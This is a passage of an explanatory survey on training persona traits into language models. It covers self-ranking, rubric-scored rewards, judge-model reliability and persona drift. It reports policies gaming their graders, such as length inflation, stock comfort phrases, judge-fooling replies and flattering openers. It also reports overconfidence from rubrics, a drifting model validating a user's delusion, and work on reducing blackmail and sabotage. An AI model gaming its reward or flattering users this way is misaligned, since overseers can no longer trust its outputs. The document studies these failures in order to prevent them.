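For the first part of the new data, the researchers gave the model ten prompts and collected 1,000 responses to each. The prompts asked the model to write, for example, a Wikipedia-style biography of itself, a diary entry for future versions of itself to remember, or a letter to an earlier version that had not yet developed a sense of self. A nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI" and listed eight principles it lived by.

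The model had its constitution in its instructions while it wrote these 10,000 self-reflections, and the researchers removed the constitution afterwards. So the self-reflections are partly another way of training the constitution into the model, this time as explicit statements in its own words. Maiya and colleagues also hoped the model would add finer details of character that the constitution doesn't mention.

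The second part consists of 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which the model talks to a copy of itself. In half, the instructions gave the two copies complete freedom, and in the other half they invited the model to reflect on itself. Some became thoughtful discussions of values and goals, while in another, two sarcastic copies described watching paint dry in extreme detail. The prose in the conversations was much more varied than in the self-reflections, and including them made the trained models less repetitive. The researchers settled on ten turns because shorter conversations were less creative and longer ones were more likely to become too esoteric to understand.

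The added stage appears to help the persona last. When the original model wrote the first answer in a conversation, the fully trained models were better than the DPO-only ones at returning to character in the second, scoring 0.86 to 0.95 against 0.66 to 0.84. The reason is less clear, because the introspective data adds roughly eight million tokens to the six million or so used for DPO, and almost any further training on the persona might have helped. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data to find out.

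This kind of data is also weak for training traits such as curiosity. A model that writes a thousand biographies calling itself curious gets a lot of practice at describing itself that way, but it may not learn to ask better questions.

### Self-ranking compared with human ratings

A developer could instead pay people to rank the answers. Constitutional AI is still the most useful comparison of the two approaches, because Bai and colleagues trained models on each kind of label and had people judge the results. They studied harmlessness, so their results are only indirect evidence about warmth or curiosity.

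Self-ranking takes less human effort. Bai and colleagues obtained 182,831 comparisons about harm from a model with 16 principles, while people had to judge each of their 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. Trait lists go through many revisions, and the savings grow with each one because the developer can generate new labels without hiring people to rate the answers again. Willison, commenting in 2024 on the Claude 3 method, judged that it still needed a lot of human work but significantly less than training on human feedback.

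Models can also produce more messages than people can. Of the messages Bai and colleagues used to provoke harmful answers, people wrote 42,496 and a model wrote 140,335. For Claude 3's character training, Claude wrote everything. But more messages don't guarantee a wider range of situations. A model asked for messages relevant to curiosity will probably write ones that obviously invite it, such as a puzzle or a question about what Claude finds interesting. It is less likely to write a request for a persuasive letter due in an hour, where curiosity matters although nobody has mentioned it. Real users naturally send such requests. Mixing in general requests, as Maiya and colleagues did with LIMA, should help for the same reason.

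The two kinds of grader agreed fairly well on harm. Bai and colleagues tested them on 438 pairs of answers that researchers had already ranked for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. About half the pairs were new and deliberately harder, because models already chose correctly on well over 90% of the old ones. Large language models came close to the accuracy of preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels, especially when they reasoned in writing before choosing. Bai and colleagues expected from the trend that models above 52 billion parameters would match the preference models. But both kinds of grader were scored against the researchers' own rankings, and traits leave more room for disagreement than harm does.

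The comparison between the trained assistants looks even better for AI labels. Crowdworkers talked to the assistants and preferred those trained on AI labels for harm to those trained on human labels. But the workers who provided the human labels had only been asked which answer was more harmful or harmless, and they had often rewarded evasive replies such as "I can't answer that". For the final test, the researchers told workers to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one if both were equally harmless, which penalized a habit that the assistants trained on human labels had learned. Part of the advantage of AI labels may therefore have come from better instructions, and people given the same instructions from the start might have produced better labels too.

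Each approach also had its own bias. The human labels led to evasion, while training too long on the AI labels led the assistant to answer most provocative messages with stock phrases of comfort, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it clearly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. Nobody had set out to train warmth, but the assistant had learned a surface marker of it. The principle about a polite and friendly person may have contributed, though Bai and colleagues didn't test that. Rewriting some principles to discourage overreaction and using all 16 principles instead of one both seemed to help.

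Individual raters' quirks partly cancel out across a large group, although the crowdworkers' preference for evasive answers shows that a group can share a bias. Self-ranking offers less protection against such errors because the same model writes and ranks the answers, and may overlook the same fault both times. Kutasov and colleagues found a similar problem when choosing training conversations to reduce blackmail and sabotage in Claude Sonnet 4. Choosing them by their scores from the preference model used in Claude's ordinary training worked worse than instructing a language model to check whether the assistant had misbehaved. They believe the preference model, like Claude itself, was poor at recognising good behaviour in those situations.

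## Scoring traits with rubrics and judge models

The other main way to train a trait is reinforcement learning with scores from a judge model, a language model instructed to score answers. The policy writes several answers to the same message, and the judge model scores each one against a rubric, a written set of criteria. These scores are the reward, so this method doesn't need preference pairs. *Kardia-R1* (2025) and *PERM* (2026) both describe training empathy this way.

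Unlike basic DPO, this method scores new kinds of answer as the policy starts to write them. But it also gives the policy many chances to find answers that the judge overrates.

### Scoring an answer against its group

A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each answer's score with the others in its group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group's scores

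A positive advantage makes the answer's words more likely and a negative one makes them less likely. A larger advantage has a stronger effect.

Suppose the policy writes four answers to the argument about speed cameras: the plain, combined and showy ones, and an agreeing answer that tells the user the council should buy the cameras. A judge given the rewritten description of curiosity scores them out of 10. The scores have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3.08.

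| Answer | Score | Difference from average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 8 | +3 | +0.97 |
| Combined | 8 | +3 | +0.97 |
| Showy | 3 | −2 | −0.65 |
| Agreeing | 1 | −4 | −1.30 |

The judge can give the plain and combined answers the same score, which a strict ranking doesn't allow. But an advantage applies to the whole answer, so training on the combined answer still makes "What a fascinating question!" more likely. Training on the showy answer, which opens with the same words but has a negative advantage, partly offsets this increase.

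Now suppose the policy has improved and writes only plain and combined answers, two of each. The judge is slightly biased toward enthusiasm, so it scores the plain answers 8 and the combined ones 9. The average is 8.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the plain answers get −1 and the combined ones get +1. Those four words now matter almost as much as noticing the flaw did before. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies whatever differences remain, so a judge's small biases can matter most once the policy has learned the main lesson.

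### One overall score or a checklist

A judge can score a trait such as directness as a whole, or check an answer for particular acts. Suppose a user has saved £40,000 to open a café and asks whether they are ready to sign the lease. The rent is £3,000 a month, and they expect to take a year to make a profit. A direct assistant would point out that a year's rent is £36,000, which leaves £4,000, plus whatever the café earns, for equipment, stock and staff.

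The policy writes two answers. The *blunt answer* is "I'll be straight with you, because nobody else will. Running a café is brutal, and most people have no idea what they're in for. Go back and look at your numbers." The *card-reader answer* is "No, not yet. You haven't budgeted for a card reader. Get a quote for one before you sign."

For an overall score, the developer might instruct the judge: "Rate from 1 to 10 how direct this answer is. A direct assistant says plainly what it thinks, even when the user may not want to hear it." A checklist might look like this, with the marks each answer would get:

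| Criterion | Weight | Blunt answer | Card-reader answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first sentence answers the question | 3 | No | Yes |
| The answer names a specific problem with the plan | 3 | No | Yes |
| The answer tells the user what to do next | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| The answer doesn't open with a compliment | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| The answer announces its own honesty | −2 | Yes | No |

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the standard way to turn these marks into a reward. The developer adds up the weights of the criteria the answer meets, divides by the total positive weight, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The blunt answer gets (2 + 1 − 2) / 9, or 0.11, and the card-reader answer gets 9 / 9, or 1.

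A judge giving an overall score could easily prefer the blunt answer because it sounds like someone who doesn't soften bad news, even though it never states whether the user is ready. A judge using the checklist would catch that omission, but would give full marks to an answer that raises a trivial problem and avoids the serious one. A judge looking at the whole answer might notice the evasion, but no checklist item covers it.

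The developer could add a criterion for this message, such as "says that the rent could use up most of the savings", with a weight of 4. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses criteria specific to each message for subjects without a single right answer. As with the speed cameras, someone has to find the problem before the judge can check for it.

Even then, an answer can make up for missing the important criterion by meeting easier ones, which *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* calls compensation. The card-reader answer now gets 9 / 13, or 0.69. An answer consisting only of "What a lovely idea! The rent could take £36,000 of your £40,000 in the first year" scores lower, at 7 / 13, or 0.54, even though it includes what the user most needs to know.

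One remedy is to give credit only when an answer meets a whole group of criteria. *PERM* has a similar safeguard for empathy. Its judges separately score how well a reply resonates with the user's feelings, how it expresses this, and whether the user would feel understood. The reward is the harmonic mean of the three scores, which drops sharply if any one of them is low. Scores of 1, 1 and 0.25 have an ordinary average of 0.75 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. *Rubrics as Rewards* also describes a compromise in which the judge sees the whole checklist but gives one overall score, so the developer doesn't have to tune the criteria's weights.

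The value of a checklist depends on its criteria. The prompt for writing them in *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) calls for one sentence about an observable behaviour, and counts a criterion as useful only if good and bad attempts would get different verdicts. A yes-or-no criterion can still test wording rather than help. *Dual Optimal* (2026) includes "Is the tone considerate and non-hostile?" among its criteria for empathy, which a polite but useless reply would pass. *EMPA* (2026) tries to guard against performative empathy by making the judge quote the text that supports each rating. This makes the rating easier to check, but the judge can cite "that sounds really hard" as evidence as easily as it can cite useful help.

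### Do checklists make judges more reliable?

Checklists can make judges agree with one another much more closely. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of biomedical research questions, replacing free scores on a few abstract qualities with a fixed checklist for each question raised the correlation between model judges from 0.35 to 0.82. But this doesn't show that the judges agreed with people. For example, every judge that applied the first café checklist correctly would give the card-reader answer full marks, whether or not people thought it deserved them.

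*Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) reports that people scoring students' written responses in economics disagreed on most of the criteria but agreed more about overall quality. Splitting a trait into criteria may therefore make scoring less reliable if the criteria are vague.

The kind of criterion matters for model judges too. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), they agreed with experts 78–84% of the time on whether an answer addressed the requirements, but only 50–66% on whether its execution was clear. People sometimes disagree with each other as much as they disagree with a model judge. For *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026), three people and a model judge applied the same checklists to 100 pairs of responses. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the judge's agreement with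 each person ranged from 0.60 to 0.70, and agreement among the people was 0.62. Replacing that judge with a person would probably not have made the scores more consistent.

Even when scoring is reliable, the policy may learn some criteria better than others. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a short training run on prompts with about seven expert-written criteria each. Criteria about style, phrasing and format improved most, while some about content and facts remained unmet. Those prompts tested instruction-following, but a checklist for a trait could have the same problem if it mixes easy criteria about wording with harder ones about substance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how policies learn to exploit rubrics in medicine and science.

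### Kimi K2's rules against praise

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, used rubrics to train Kimi K2, a large model it released in 2025. Programs could check much of K2's work in mathematics and coding. For creative writing and open-ended questions, K2 judged its own answers. As the actor, it wrote several answers to each message, and as the critic, it compared them two at a time against a set of rubrics and ranked them. The training then compared each answer's reward with the group average, but didn't divide by the standard deviation. Dividing by it can magnify small differences, as it did in the example with scores of 8 and 9.

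Moonshot's core rubrics cover clarity, engagement and objectivity. The engagement rubric asks for relevant observations and a judicious use of follow-up questions, and the objectivity rubric marks down flattery. Moonshot added two stricter rules to prevent reward hacking, in which a policy finds ways to score highly without doing what the developer wanted:

- An answer must not begin by complimenting the user or the question, as in "That's a beautiful question".
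- An answer must not explain why it is good or how well it has met the request.

The rule against opening praise would favor the plain answer about speed cameras over the combined one, which breaks it. The rule against self-justification removes sentences that might impress a judge without helping the user. Both rules concern wording, so they are fairly easy to check, but a policy can also follow them without becoming any more curious or honest. It could also avoid the first rule by moving the compliment to the second sentence, though the objectivity rubric should still penalize that.

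Moonshot acknowledges that the rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even when the matter is uncertain. The rules penalize disclaimers such as "I might be wrong", and the core rubrics reward a single clear answer when the user expects a choice, so K2 may overstate its certainty. In the café example, "probably not" is more accurate than "no" because sales might cover some of the rent, but a judge using these rubrics could prefer "no". Other developers who want a direct model could make it overconfident in the same way.

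Moonshot kept training the critic on tasks with checkable answers, expecting its better judgment to carry over to subjective tasks. This could plausibly help the critic spot contradictions and unsupported claims, but it seems less likely to help it judge whether a joke is welcome. Because the actor and the critic are the same model, they may also share blind spots, as with Claude 3's self-ranking.

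### Echo-N1: when a better judge is a worse reward

In *Echo-N1*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a companion chatbot with 32 billion parameters to be empathetic and to talk like a person. They first tried general-purpose models as judges of humanlike wording, asking each model to decide whether a person or a machine had written a piece of text. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 51%.

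When the researchers used this kind of judge as the reward, its scores kept rising while the policy's replies became stranger. One was an impassioned speech about secular morality that ended "you, my hero, you, my light, you, you, you". Gemini was 95% confident that a person had written it, and explained the broken repetition as a sign of overflowing emotion. On a collection of these strange replies, the three models were right only 13% to 32% of the time. (The researchers had collected them because they fooled a judge, so low accuracy was to be expected.)

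Zhang and colleagues then trained two judges of their own on text with known human or machine authors. They gave one judge only the reply and the other both the reply and the conversation before it.

| Judge | Accuracy on ordinary examples | Accuracy on the strange replies |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the reply | 91% | 91% |
| Reads the conversation too | 89% | 31% |

The judge that reads only the reply looks better on these figures, but when it was used as a reward, the policy learned to write replies that sounded natural and ignored the logic of the conversation. The judge could not mark these replies down because it did not see what the user had said. Zhang and colleagues therefore used the judge that reads the conversation, despite its poor result on the strange replies. To teach it to consider whether a reply fitted, they swapped the final user messages of two conversations in some of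 its training examples.

The case against general-purpose judges is weaker for empathy. Zhang and colleagues conclude that such models are unreliable judges of both humanlike wording and empathy, but Gemini did well at choosing the more empathetic of two replies. The judge they trained was slightly more accurate than Gemini on examples like its training data (93% to 89%), but much less accurate on replies written by Kimi K2, which were unlike its training data (69% to 92%). The more convincing reason for training their own judge is that Gemini needed instructions thousands of tokens long to judge well, and using them throughout training would have been slow and expensive.

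WorldPM, a preference model that scores a reply without writing out any reasoning, was the most accurate judge on the familiar examples, at 98%. But it quickly failed as a reward. The policy's replies grew to the maximum length, whatever their quality, because WorldPM had learned to reward length itself. The preferred replies in its training data had usually been longer.

Two changes delayed this failure but did not prevent it. The first rewarded a reply according to whether it beat a fixed reference answer, which moved the start of the failure from about 3,000 training samples to about 4,000. The second replaced the sliding score with a win or loss. Training was steadier with the researchers' own empathy judge, which reasons in writing and compares each reply with a reference answer.

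The finished model improved in more than tone. In 30 simulated conversations with users in emotional difficulty, each lasting 12 to 45 turns, it met the researchers' standard for success in 14, while the original model met it in none. But Gemini scored those conversations and had also written the reference answers that the model had to beat in training, so some of the improvement may reflect the kind of empathy Gemini scores highly. The training also lowered the model's score from 45 to 35 on a test of skills such as remembering the conversation and keeping a consistent identity. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the score to 29, and reinforcement learning then recovered part of the loss.

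### Can a judge recognise a trait in conduct?

A judge might still recognise a trait from what someone does, even when the wording reveals little. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, while studying how a language model represents personality. For several hundred pairs of opposite traits, such as cowardly and brave, they had a model write short situations in which people with each trait would act differently. The situations couldn't mention either trait, and neither course of action was supposed to be easier or more ethical.

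Qwen 2.5-7B then played fictional characters known for one trait or the other and described what those characters would do. A judge model, GPT-4.1 mini, placed each response on a scale from 0 to 100 between the two traits. To check the judge, four people read 100 responses covering 10 pairs of traits. They didn't know which trait Qwen had been asked to show, and for each response they chose one of the two traits or "hard to tell".

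On average, two people agreed on 76% of the responses, and the judge agreed with them on 73%. People saw a clear trait in 79% of the responses. Geng and colleagues kept only responses that scored strongly for the intended trait, and among those in the sample, people saw that trait in 79%, couldn't tell in 15%, and saw the opposite trait in 6%. A judge can therefore recognise traits in described behaviour about as well as people do, at least when the responses are meant to show them strongly.

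Character training requires finer judgments. Geng and colleagues regard detailed numerical scores from judge models as unreliable, so they used theirs only to sort responses into three broad groups. GRPO uses the exact scores, so when all the answers in a group are fairly good, training can depend on whether the judge gives an answer 8 or 9. Their study gives no reason to trust a difference that small.

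The responses also only described behaviour. A policy that writes "I would check the crash records first" hasn't checked anything. When an assistant has tools, a judge could look at its actual searches and other actions, but in ordinary conversation an assistant acts mostly by writing.

Geng and colleagues also found that a character's speech can give a misleading picture of their personality. They fed characters' quoted lines to Qwen, estimated each personality from the model's internal activity, and compared the estimates with ratings from people who knew the characters. The estimates and ratings agreed to some degree for most characters but were opposed for about 7%. Little John's blunt lines made him seem cold and self-interested, but people rated him as a warm companion. The raters knew what he did in the story, whereas the model had only his lines. A judge scoring a single answer from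 an assistant has similarly limited evidence.

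## Rewarding a persona that stays consistent

An assistant can do well on every answer and still seem like a different character by the end of a conversation. A rubric that grades one answer at a time won't catch this, because the judge never compares that answer with earlier ones. Researchers call this change *persona drift*, and some have tried to remove it by rewarding consistency during training.

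Persona consistency covers two rather different problems. A model told to play a character tends to slip back into being an ordinary assistant. *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) mentions simulated patients with depression who become cheerful after a single exchange. An ordinary assistant can also slip from its usual persona into another. Research on consistency rewards has mostly dealt with assigned characters, but a company that sells an assistant has more reason to worry about the usual persona slipping.

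### How personas drift

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues had Llama 2 70B talk to itself and found significant persona drift within eight rounds. One suspected cause is that the persona instructions come at the start, and the model gives them less weight as the conversation grows. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) adds that models tend to return to their default patterns, and that a habit of agreeing with people may pull them away from personas that behave in socially unexpected ways. In *OSPD*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that a model also reads its own earlier replies, so one out-of-character reply affects all the later ones.

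Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *ContextEcho* that drift in real work did not grow steadily with the length of a conversation, as it would if these explanations were complete. They collected 57 long sessions, mostly of people programming with AI agents, copied each conversation at several points, and asked each copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best. As a control, they replaced the session with meaningless text of the same length. After the meaningless text, a model might say that it had no preferences, but after a real session it might choose Python and praise the instant feedback.

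Ding and colleagues tried one of these sessions on 23 models. On a 0-to-3 scale for assistant-like manner, 17 of them scored at least 0.3 points lower after the session than after the meaningless text. But when the researchers tested Claude Sonnet 5 on all 57 sessions, the shift was already there at the first checkpoint and shrank slightly afterwards. Its size also depended on the judge, and judges from five model families disagreed on whether the average shift was towards or away from the usual manner. In a later extension to newer models, Claude Opus 5 shifted by 1.2 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

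It's debatable whether this counts as losing character. Ding and colleagues treat "I don't have preferences" as the correct answer, but a developer who wanted a direct assistant might well prefer "Python". Answering "Python" would also fit Anthropic's aim for Claude 3 to be honest about its leanings.

The subject of the conversation seems to matter more than its length. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for drift in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They used three models whose weights are public: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. Each model answered 240 questions while playing each of 275 characters, such as an editor, a jester or a ghost, and then answered the same questions as itself. The researchers averaged the activations for each character and took a difference:

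Assistant Axis = average activation as the assistant − average activation across the characters

A model's position along this direction shows how assistant-like its internal state is. Lu and colleagues found nearly the same direction when they searched for the main way the characters differed from one another, without using information about which ones resembled an assistant.

They then had other models play the user in conversations of up to 15 turns, 100 for each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the assistant end while helping with code or writing, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. Requests for a checklist or a technical explanation kept a model near the assistant end, while emotional disclosures and demands that it describe its own experience moved it away.

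The latest user message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous answer. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before. A long conversation may therefore cause drift mainly by changing what users write, at least in these three models.

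This kind of drift can hurt people. In one simulated conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering a new kind of AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen had been cautious at first, but by then it had moved far from the assistant end and replied, "You're not losing touch with reality." Distance from the assistant end isn't always dangerous, though. A model playing an angel is about as far from it as one playing a demon, but only the model playing the demon often gives harmful answers.

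### Three measures of consistency

To train against drift, a developer needs a score for it. Abdulhai and colleagues propose three, all of which use a judge model to compare two texts, x and y. Its output, J(x, y), is 1 if the texts are consistent and 0 if they conflict. In the formulas, P is the persona description, T is the number of lines the model speaks, and r_t is line t.

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of lines that fit the persona description:

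prompt-to-line = (1/T) × sum of J(P, r_t) for t = 1 to T

*Line-to-line consistency* is the share of lines, from the second onwards, that conflict with none of the model's earlier lines:

line-to-line = (1/(T − 1)) × sum of [the minimum of J(r_i, r_t) over all i < t] for t = 2 to T

*Question-and-answer consistency* uses K questions about the persona. The model answers all of them after every line, and the judge compares each answer, â_(t,k), with the correct one, a_k:

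question-and-answer = (1/(T × K)) × sum of J(a_k, â_(t,k)) over all lines t and questions k

Suppose the persona is a chef who has never eaten meat. The chef mentions this in nine of ten lines, but in line 5 recalls enjoying a steak. Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of lines that fit the description, so it is 0.9.

Line-to-line consistency is much lower. Lines 2, 3 and 4 conflict with nothing before them and earn a point each. Line 5 conflicts with the first four and earns nothing. Lines 6 to 10 return to the persona, but each conflicts with line 5 and also earns nothing, because the formula takes a minimum and a single conflict is enough to make it zero. The score is 3/9, or 0.33. If the line about the steak had come at line 10 instead, the score would have been 8/9.

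Now suppose the chef loves steak in every line. The lines agree with one another, so line-to-line consistency is a perfect 1.0, but prompt-to-line consistency is 0.

| Lines about loving steak | Prompt-to-line | Line-to-line |
|---|---|---|
| Line 5 only | 0.9 | 0.33 |
| Line 10 only | 0.9 | 0.89 |
| All ten | 0 | 1.0 |

Abdulhai and colleagues print a conversation that comes close to the last case. The persona was Ethan, who grew up in Wisconsin and works on sustainability at a brewery. In his first line, the model said he came from the Pacific Northwest and worked in search and rescue, and it kept to this story afterwards. The judge flagged the first two lines but passed the next three, because it was given each line without the rest of the conversation, and a remark about teaching people to look after the wilderness also fits the assigned persona. The conversation scored 0.6 on prompt-to-line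 consistency, although the model based all of it on a background that contradicted the persona.

Line-to-line consistency would also be a poor reward. After praising steak in line 5, the chef earns nothing by returning to the persona, which contradicts line 5, or by praising steak again, which contradicts the first four lines. The chef can avoid a contradiction only by no longer talking about food. Prompt-to-line consistency rewards the chef for returning to the persona in the next line.

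For question-and-answer consistency, the judge writes five multiple-choice questions from the persona, and the model answers them after each line, so ten lines produce 50 answers. If the steak led the chef to get one question wrong from line 5 onwards, six answers would be wrong and the score would be 0.88. But the model still has its background in its context when it answers, so it could reread the background and answer correctly even if the conversation had long since departed from it.

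### How well the judge agrees with people

Abdulhai and colleagues asked 30 people to rate the consistency of lines from these dialogues and compared their ratings with the judge's. In the paper's tables, the judge and the people agreed on 75% to 90% of verdicts about prompt-to-line consistency, 90% to 94% about line-to-line consistency, and 50% to 78% about question-and-answer consistency, depending on the type of conversation.

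The overall averages are less clear because the paper's tables and text differ. In the tables, the judge agreed with people 80% of the time, and people agreed with each other 73% of the time. The text gives 77% and 69%. The discrepancy is larger after correcting for chance, with agreement among people at 0.30 in the tables but only 0.06 in the text. In both versions, the judge agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other. Consistency is evidently hard to judge, and a reward based on it will reflect one of several possible interpretations.

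Abdulhai and colleagues chose prompt-to-line consistency as their reward, partly because they considered it the closest match to human intuition. Their tables don't really support that reason, since line-to-line consistency matched people's ratings about as well or better in all three types of conversation. The choice still makes sense, because prompt-to-line consistency doesn't reward a model for keeping up the wrong persona.

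### Training simulated people to stay in character

Abdulhai and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to simulate users rather than assistants, in three roles: a partner in open conversation, a student with a particular learning style, and a patient in therapy. Developers use such simulations to train and test other AI systems, such as tutors. A simulated student who changes learning style to please the teacher is a bad test of a tutor.

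The researchers first fine-tuned the model on conversations written by three small models. Then they trained it with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the model. The model held whole conversations, and the judge, Llama 3.1 70B, compared each line with the persona to produce the reward. For comparison, the researchers tried Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), which learns from a fixed set of lines labelled good or bad. The table shows prompt-to-line consistency in new conversations.

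| Role | Original model | Fine-tuning only | KTO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation partner | 0.619 | 0.980 | 0.968 | 0.981 |
| Student | 0.824 | 0.826 | 0.585 | 0.994 |
| Patient | 0.657 | 0.561 | 0.339 | 0.904 |

PPO's relative gains over the original model were 58.5% in open conversation (from 0.619 to 0.981), 20.6% in education and 37.6% in mental health. Almost none of the gain in open conversation came from the consistency reward, because fine-tuning alone had already reached 0.980, but the reward mattered for the other two roles. Fine-tuning made the patient less consistent, and PPO, which started from the fine-tuned version, then raised the score to 0.904. The patient's score still fell from 0.95 in ten-line conversations to 0.88 in sixty-line ones, compared with a fall from 0.74 to 0.57 for the original model.

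The training didn't noticeably harm the model's general ability to follow instructions, and Abdulhai and colleagues report that human ratings supported the gains. But the same judge supplied the rewards and the final scores, and the printed conversations show that it could make mistakes. In one, a student likes to connect ideas from different subjects, and the judge was told to answer yes if a line contradicted the student's background. For three of the five lines, it explained that the line fitted the background but still answered yes, so the conversation scored 0.4. Some of the improvement from training may have come from writing lines that didn't cause such errors.

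Another conversation, which got a perfect score, features Anaís, a social work student who loves cooking the dishes she grew up with. All five of her lines say, in slightly different words, that food brings people or cultures together. Restating the persona is a superficial sign of consistency, and a judge that reads one line at a time can't detect the repetition.

Xu and colleagues later rebuilt this reward-based training to compare it with their own method, using characters from novels. Between 10 and 60 turns, consistency fell by 12 points out of 100 with the reward, 22 with fine-tuning alone, and 5 with their new method. In the new method, as in Dhoot and colleagues' work on risk aversion, one copy of the model teaches another that has less information. The copy being taught gets a character summary of about 100 tokens instead of a full profile of about 2,000.

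This doesn't require a consistency score as a reward, although GPT-5.1 screened out conversations that had gone too far out of character. The advantage may be smaller than these figures suggest, because Xu and colleagues built the rival version themselves, and the two methods scored 3.49 and 3.47 out of 5 for persona consistency on a separate benchmark.

### Changing for a good reason

A consistency reward can also punish a model for changing when it should. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their reward may "penalize justified shifts in tone or perspective", and they call its view of identity narrow and static.

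One simulated patient, Henry, is a construction manager who finds it hard to express emotion and hides his frustration behind jokes. He brushes off the therapist's first few questions, then admits he worries that digging into his feelings would affect his work. Finally he says he is afraid people will discover he isn't as put together as he pretends to be. The judge was given only this last line and Henry's description, without the conversation that led up to it, and marked the line as inconsistent because it was too vulnerable for him. But a real patient might open up this way, and someone using Henry to practise therapy would need him to.

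A different judge rated the simulated patients at only 40% for adaptivity after training, compared with 72% for the conversation partners and 75% for the students. Abdulhai and colleagues don't report these ratings for the original model, so it's unclear whether the reward made the patients less adaptable.

The same problem would affect an assistant. Suppose the curious assistant has told the user that the fall in crashes may be partly luck. The user replies with ten years of figures, in which the same ten junctions were the worst every year. The assistant should now say that the cameras probably helped more than it first thought. Under line-to-line consistency, that reply would score zero if the judge saw a conflict, and so would every later reply that repeated the new view.

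Prompt-to-line consistency depends on how the developer described the persona. The new reply fits a description of an assistant that looks for whatever could change the answer, but it contradicts a description of one that doubts the value of speed cameras. This is another reason to prefer broad traits to specific opinions, at least for a persona that has to last through a long conversation.

An assistant can change its manner while keeping its values. If the user then mentions that her brother died at one of the junctions, a playful assistant should stop joking, but it should still tell her the truth about the figures and care whether its advice helps her. Anthropic asks for this combination in its constitution, but a judge with the word "playful" in its persona description could give the serious reply a lower score. A better reward might check values across the whole conversation and check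 manner only against the current message. The judge would need to read the conversation to do this, as in Echo-N1.

*SPASM* (2026), on simulating personas in long dialogues, describes a measure that goes some way towards separating the two. At intervals, the researchers ask the persona about its concerns, emotions and motivation. They convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measure the distance from the answer the persona gave before the conversation began. A persona can therefore change its vocabulary without counting as drifting. But the distance doesn't show whether a change had a good reason, so a patient whose worries had eased would still seem to drift. (Whether a persona survives a direct request to drop it is a different question again, and needs its own tests.)

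### Limiting drift without a reward

A developer can also try to keep a persona consistent while the model is running, most simply by reminding the model of it. Ding and colleagues inserted a short exchange, about 78 tokens long, that told the model it was an AI assistant without preferences and showed it how to give a one-line answer. This brought nearly all the models back to their usual manner. However, an exchange with the same structure that didn't mention the persona was just as effective at getting models to follow formatting instructions again, so the reminder probably works as a general reset.

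Lu and colleagues intervene inside the model with *activation capping*, which moves the activations back only when they fall too far from the assistant end of the axis:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation at one layer of the model, v is the Assistant Axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along that axis, and τ (tau) is the lowest position allowed. Suppose v has a length of 1 and τ is 5. If the position is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so h does not change. If the position is 2, the minimum of −3 and 0 is −3, so the formula adds 3v to h and the position becomes 5.

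The researchers set τ close to the assistant's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They tested it on 1,100 prompts that try to get harmful answers by giving the model a harmful role. Capping reduced the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability. (Anthropic's summary of the work puts the reduction at roughly 50%.)

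Those figures are for deliberate attacks. The evidence that capping prevents drift in ordinary conversation comes from a few case studies, in which the researchers replayed the same user messages, so the user couldn't react to the new answers. In the one about AI consciousness, the capped Qwen no longer encouraged the user's delusion and steered them towards healthier behaviour. The result is promising, though none of the three models tested was a frontier model.

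Capping also stabilizes only how closely the model resembles its default assistant. *Many Are My Names* (2026) uses a similar direction as a measuring scale and cautions against treating it as the only correct direction for the assistant's persona. A developer might choose traits that differ from the default assistant's. Lu and colleagues found that "flippant" and "irreverent" were among the traits least like the default assistant, as was "goofy" in Qwen. When they pushed the base version of Llama 3.1 70B towards the assistant end, it described itself less often as creative, curious or open-minded. Capping might therefore make a playful or curious assistant duller as well as safer. The four ability tests, which covered instructions, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, were not designed to detect this.

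## Why graders reward the signs of a trait

Training on AI labels in Constitutional AI produced an assistant that repeated stock phrases of comfort, and a judge in the Echo-N1 work mistook a rambling speech for human emotion. Each failure has its own explanation, such as a principle that mentions friendliness. But there is also a general argument that graders of character will tend to reward surface markers, even when the developer has described the trait well and the judge gives more weight to conduct than to wording. Experiments support some steps of this argument, while the rest depend on reasoning that may be sound but that nobody has tested on a trait such as curiosity.

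### What one answer can show

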